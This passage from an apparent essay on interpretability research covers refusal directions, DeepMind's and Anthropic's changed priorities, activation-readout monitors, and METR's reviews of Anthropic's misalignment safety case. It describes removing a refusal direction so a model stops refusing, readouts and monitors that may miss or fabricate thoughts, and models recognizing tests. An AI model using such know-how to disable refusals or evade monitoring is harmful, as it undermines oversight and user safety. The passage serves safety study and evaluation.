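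Cammarata gives some reason to think this is less hopeless than it looked. Besides his estimates for Qwen, he reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, an older image model, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He calls it "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". But image models don't refuse requests, and it is still unclear whether making neurons easy to interpret would also make refusal easy to interpret.

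Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* grants that the goal might still be reachable with more time and investment, and calls it one bet among several. The team doubts it partly because the error in sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away, models compensate when researchers remove a part, and modern systems work through long chains of text and tool calls. The team also thinks it wasted much of 2024 on reducing autoencoder error, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it that far would make possible.

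The team now favors *proxy tasks*, objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal on future ones. For example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should make a model comply, and anyone can check whether it does. The team learned more about autoencoders when it tested them this way. The researchers had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

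Critics worry that this gives up too much. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that researchers who only pursue work with an obvious use won't produce theories like them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers will pursue success on a metric instead of understanding, keeping whatever beats simpler methods and dropping the rest. Refusal offers some support for this. From the start, removing the refusal direction stopped refusals, and a researcher who cared only about that result would have had no reason to ask whether the direction represents harm or refusal. But the DeepMind team also counts predictions about mechanisms as proxy tasks, and Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a bomb could cause harm would qualify.

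Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was already pessimistic about guarantees earlier in 2025. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which people understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some want from interpretability. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, introduced him as warning that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In his talk on the pivot, Nanda describes interpretability as a way to help other areas of safety, not a silver bullet. This view makes sense because a method that misses 70% of flaws, though a poor defense on its own, is still valuable alongside methods that miss different flaws.

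Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start from patterns across the whole network than build up from small parts. Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in the discussion of the DeepMind post.

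Research on refusal partly supports the argument from complexity. Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging whole activations, without trying to understand individual neurons, and it has held up in more models than any circuit has. However, this method couldn't have shown that Haiku refuses to write the bleach advertisement because mixing two chemicals is dangerous, which researchers learned by tracing smaller parts of the model. The argument is a strong reason to doubt that a complete account is possible, but a much weaker reason to avoid studying parts at all.

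In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities substantially over the previous year. The team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully, and it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

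Lindsey's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms but quite feasible to translate activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such readouts in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That caution is justified because training doesn't directly reward a readout for being true, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that a readout can contain fabricated versions of the thoughts that someone is trying to monitor. A monitor can still be useful despite some fabrications if people check what it flags. But readouts may also leave things out, so they can't be the basis for an argument that a model never has a certain kind of thought.

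### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to decide whether to use their models long before these disagreements are settled. Some publish a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one about misalignment. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

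METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

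They thought that $d$ in the earlier formula was low or unknown, and they were reassured mostly by what they believed before seeing the tests. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that can't do much damage. It will become less reassuring as models become more capable, even if every test result stays clean.

The reviewers also had incomplete evidence, because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The internal version included examples that readers of the public one could not see, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

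METR has twice reached similar verdicts on a different risk, AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence persuaded METR instead, such as its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's reviewers had extensive access to private data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

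Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can't yet verify most of what companies claim, because the claims are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or disprove. "Our model refuses dangerous requests because it recognizes harm" would be a good example. She thinks companies and outside investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

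### Citing a mechanism in a safety argument

A developer could make that claim precise enough to check. Suppose the developer argues that a model won't help with chemical weapons because requests for such help move its activations far enough along a refusal direction to cause a refusal. Readers would need to know what the claim covers, how much of the model's refusal behavior the explanation leaves unexplained, which tests the explanation has passed, and what would refute it.

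The scope includes the exact version of the model, the languages, the length of the conversations and whether the model had tools. It also includes where in the network the developer measured the direction and how they intervened on it. For each mechanistic result in their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban noted which saved versions of a model the researchers had tested and what kind of intervention they had used. If a paper didn't give these details, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded only a narrower claim. Developers could follow the same rule with their own results.

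The developer could describe the unexplained part by reporting how far it moves the activations along the refusal direction, both on average and in the worst case found, and how many refusals continue when that direction is removed. This would be more informative than saying only that the explanation covers 80% of the variance in the activations, which isn't enough because many small contributions that shift together can reverse a refusal. The developer should also say which steps they have named but not explained, which in this example would probably include how the model recognizes a chemical weapon.

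The developer should report the tests' numerical results and failures. Readers need to know whether the developer used new requests, whether random directions had any effect, and which rival explanations the tests could have ruled out. If the developer searched for exceptions and found none, it should say how many planted exceptions the same search had found and missed. It should also say whether the model showed signs of recognizing the tests.

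Finally, before testing the model, the developer should name a result that would make them withdraw the claim, such as the model answering a request for help with a chemical weapon even though the request moved the activations past the stated threshold. Tools raised the threshold in Rodríguez and colleagues' models, so a developer who had claimed one threshold for every setting would have had to withdraw the claim or restrict it to conversations. If the claim had been only that the model "recognizes harm and refuses", the developer could have kept it by saying that the model must not have recognized the harm.
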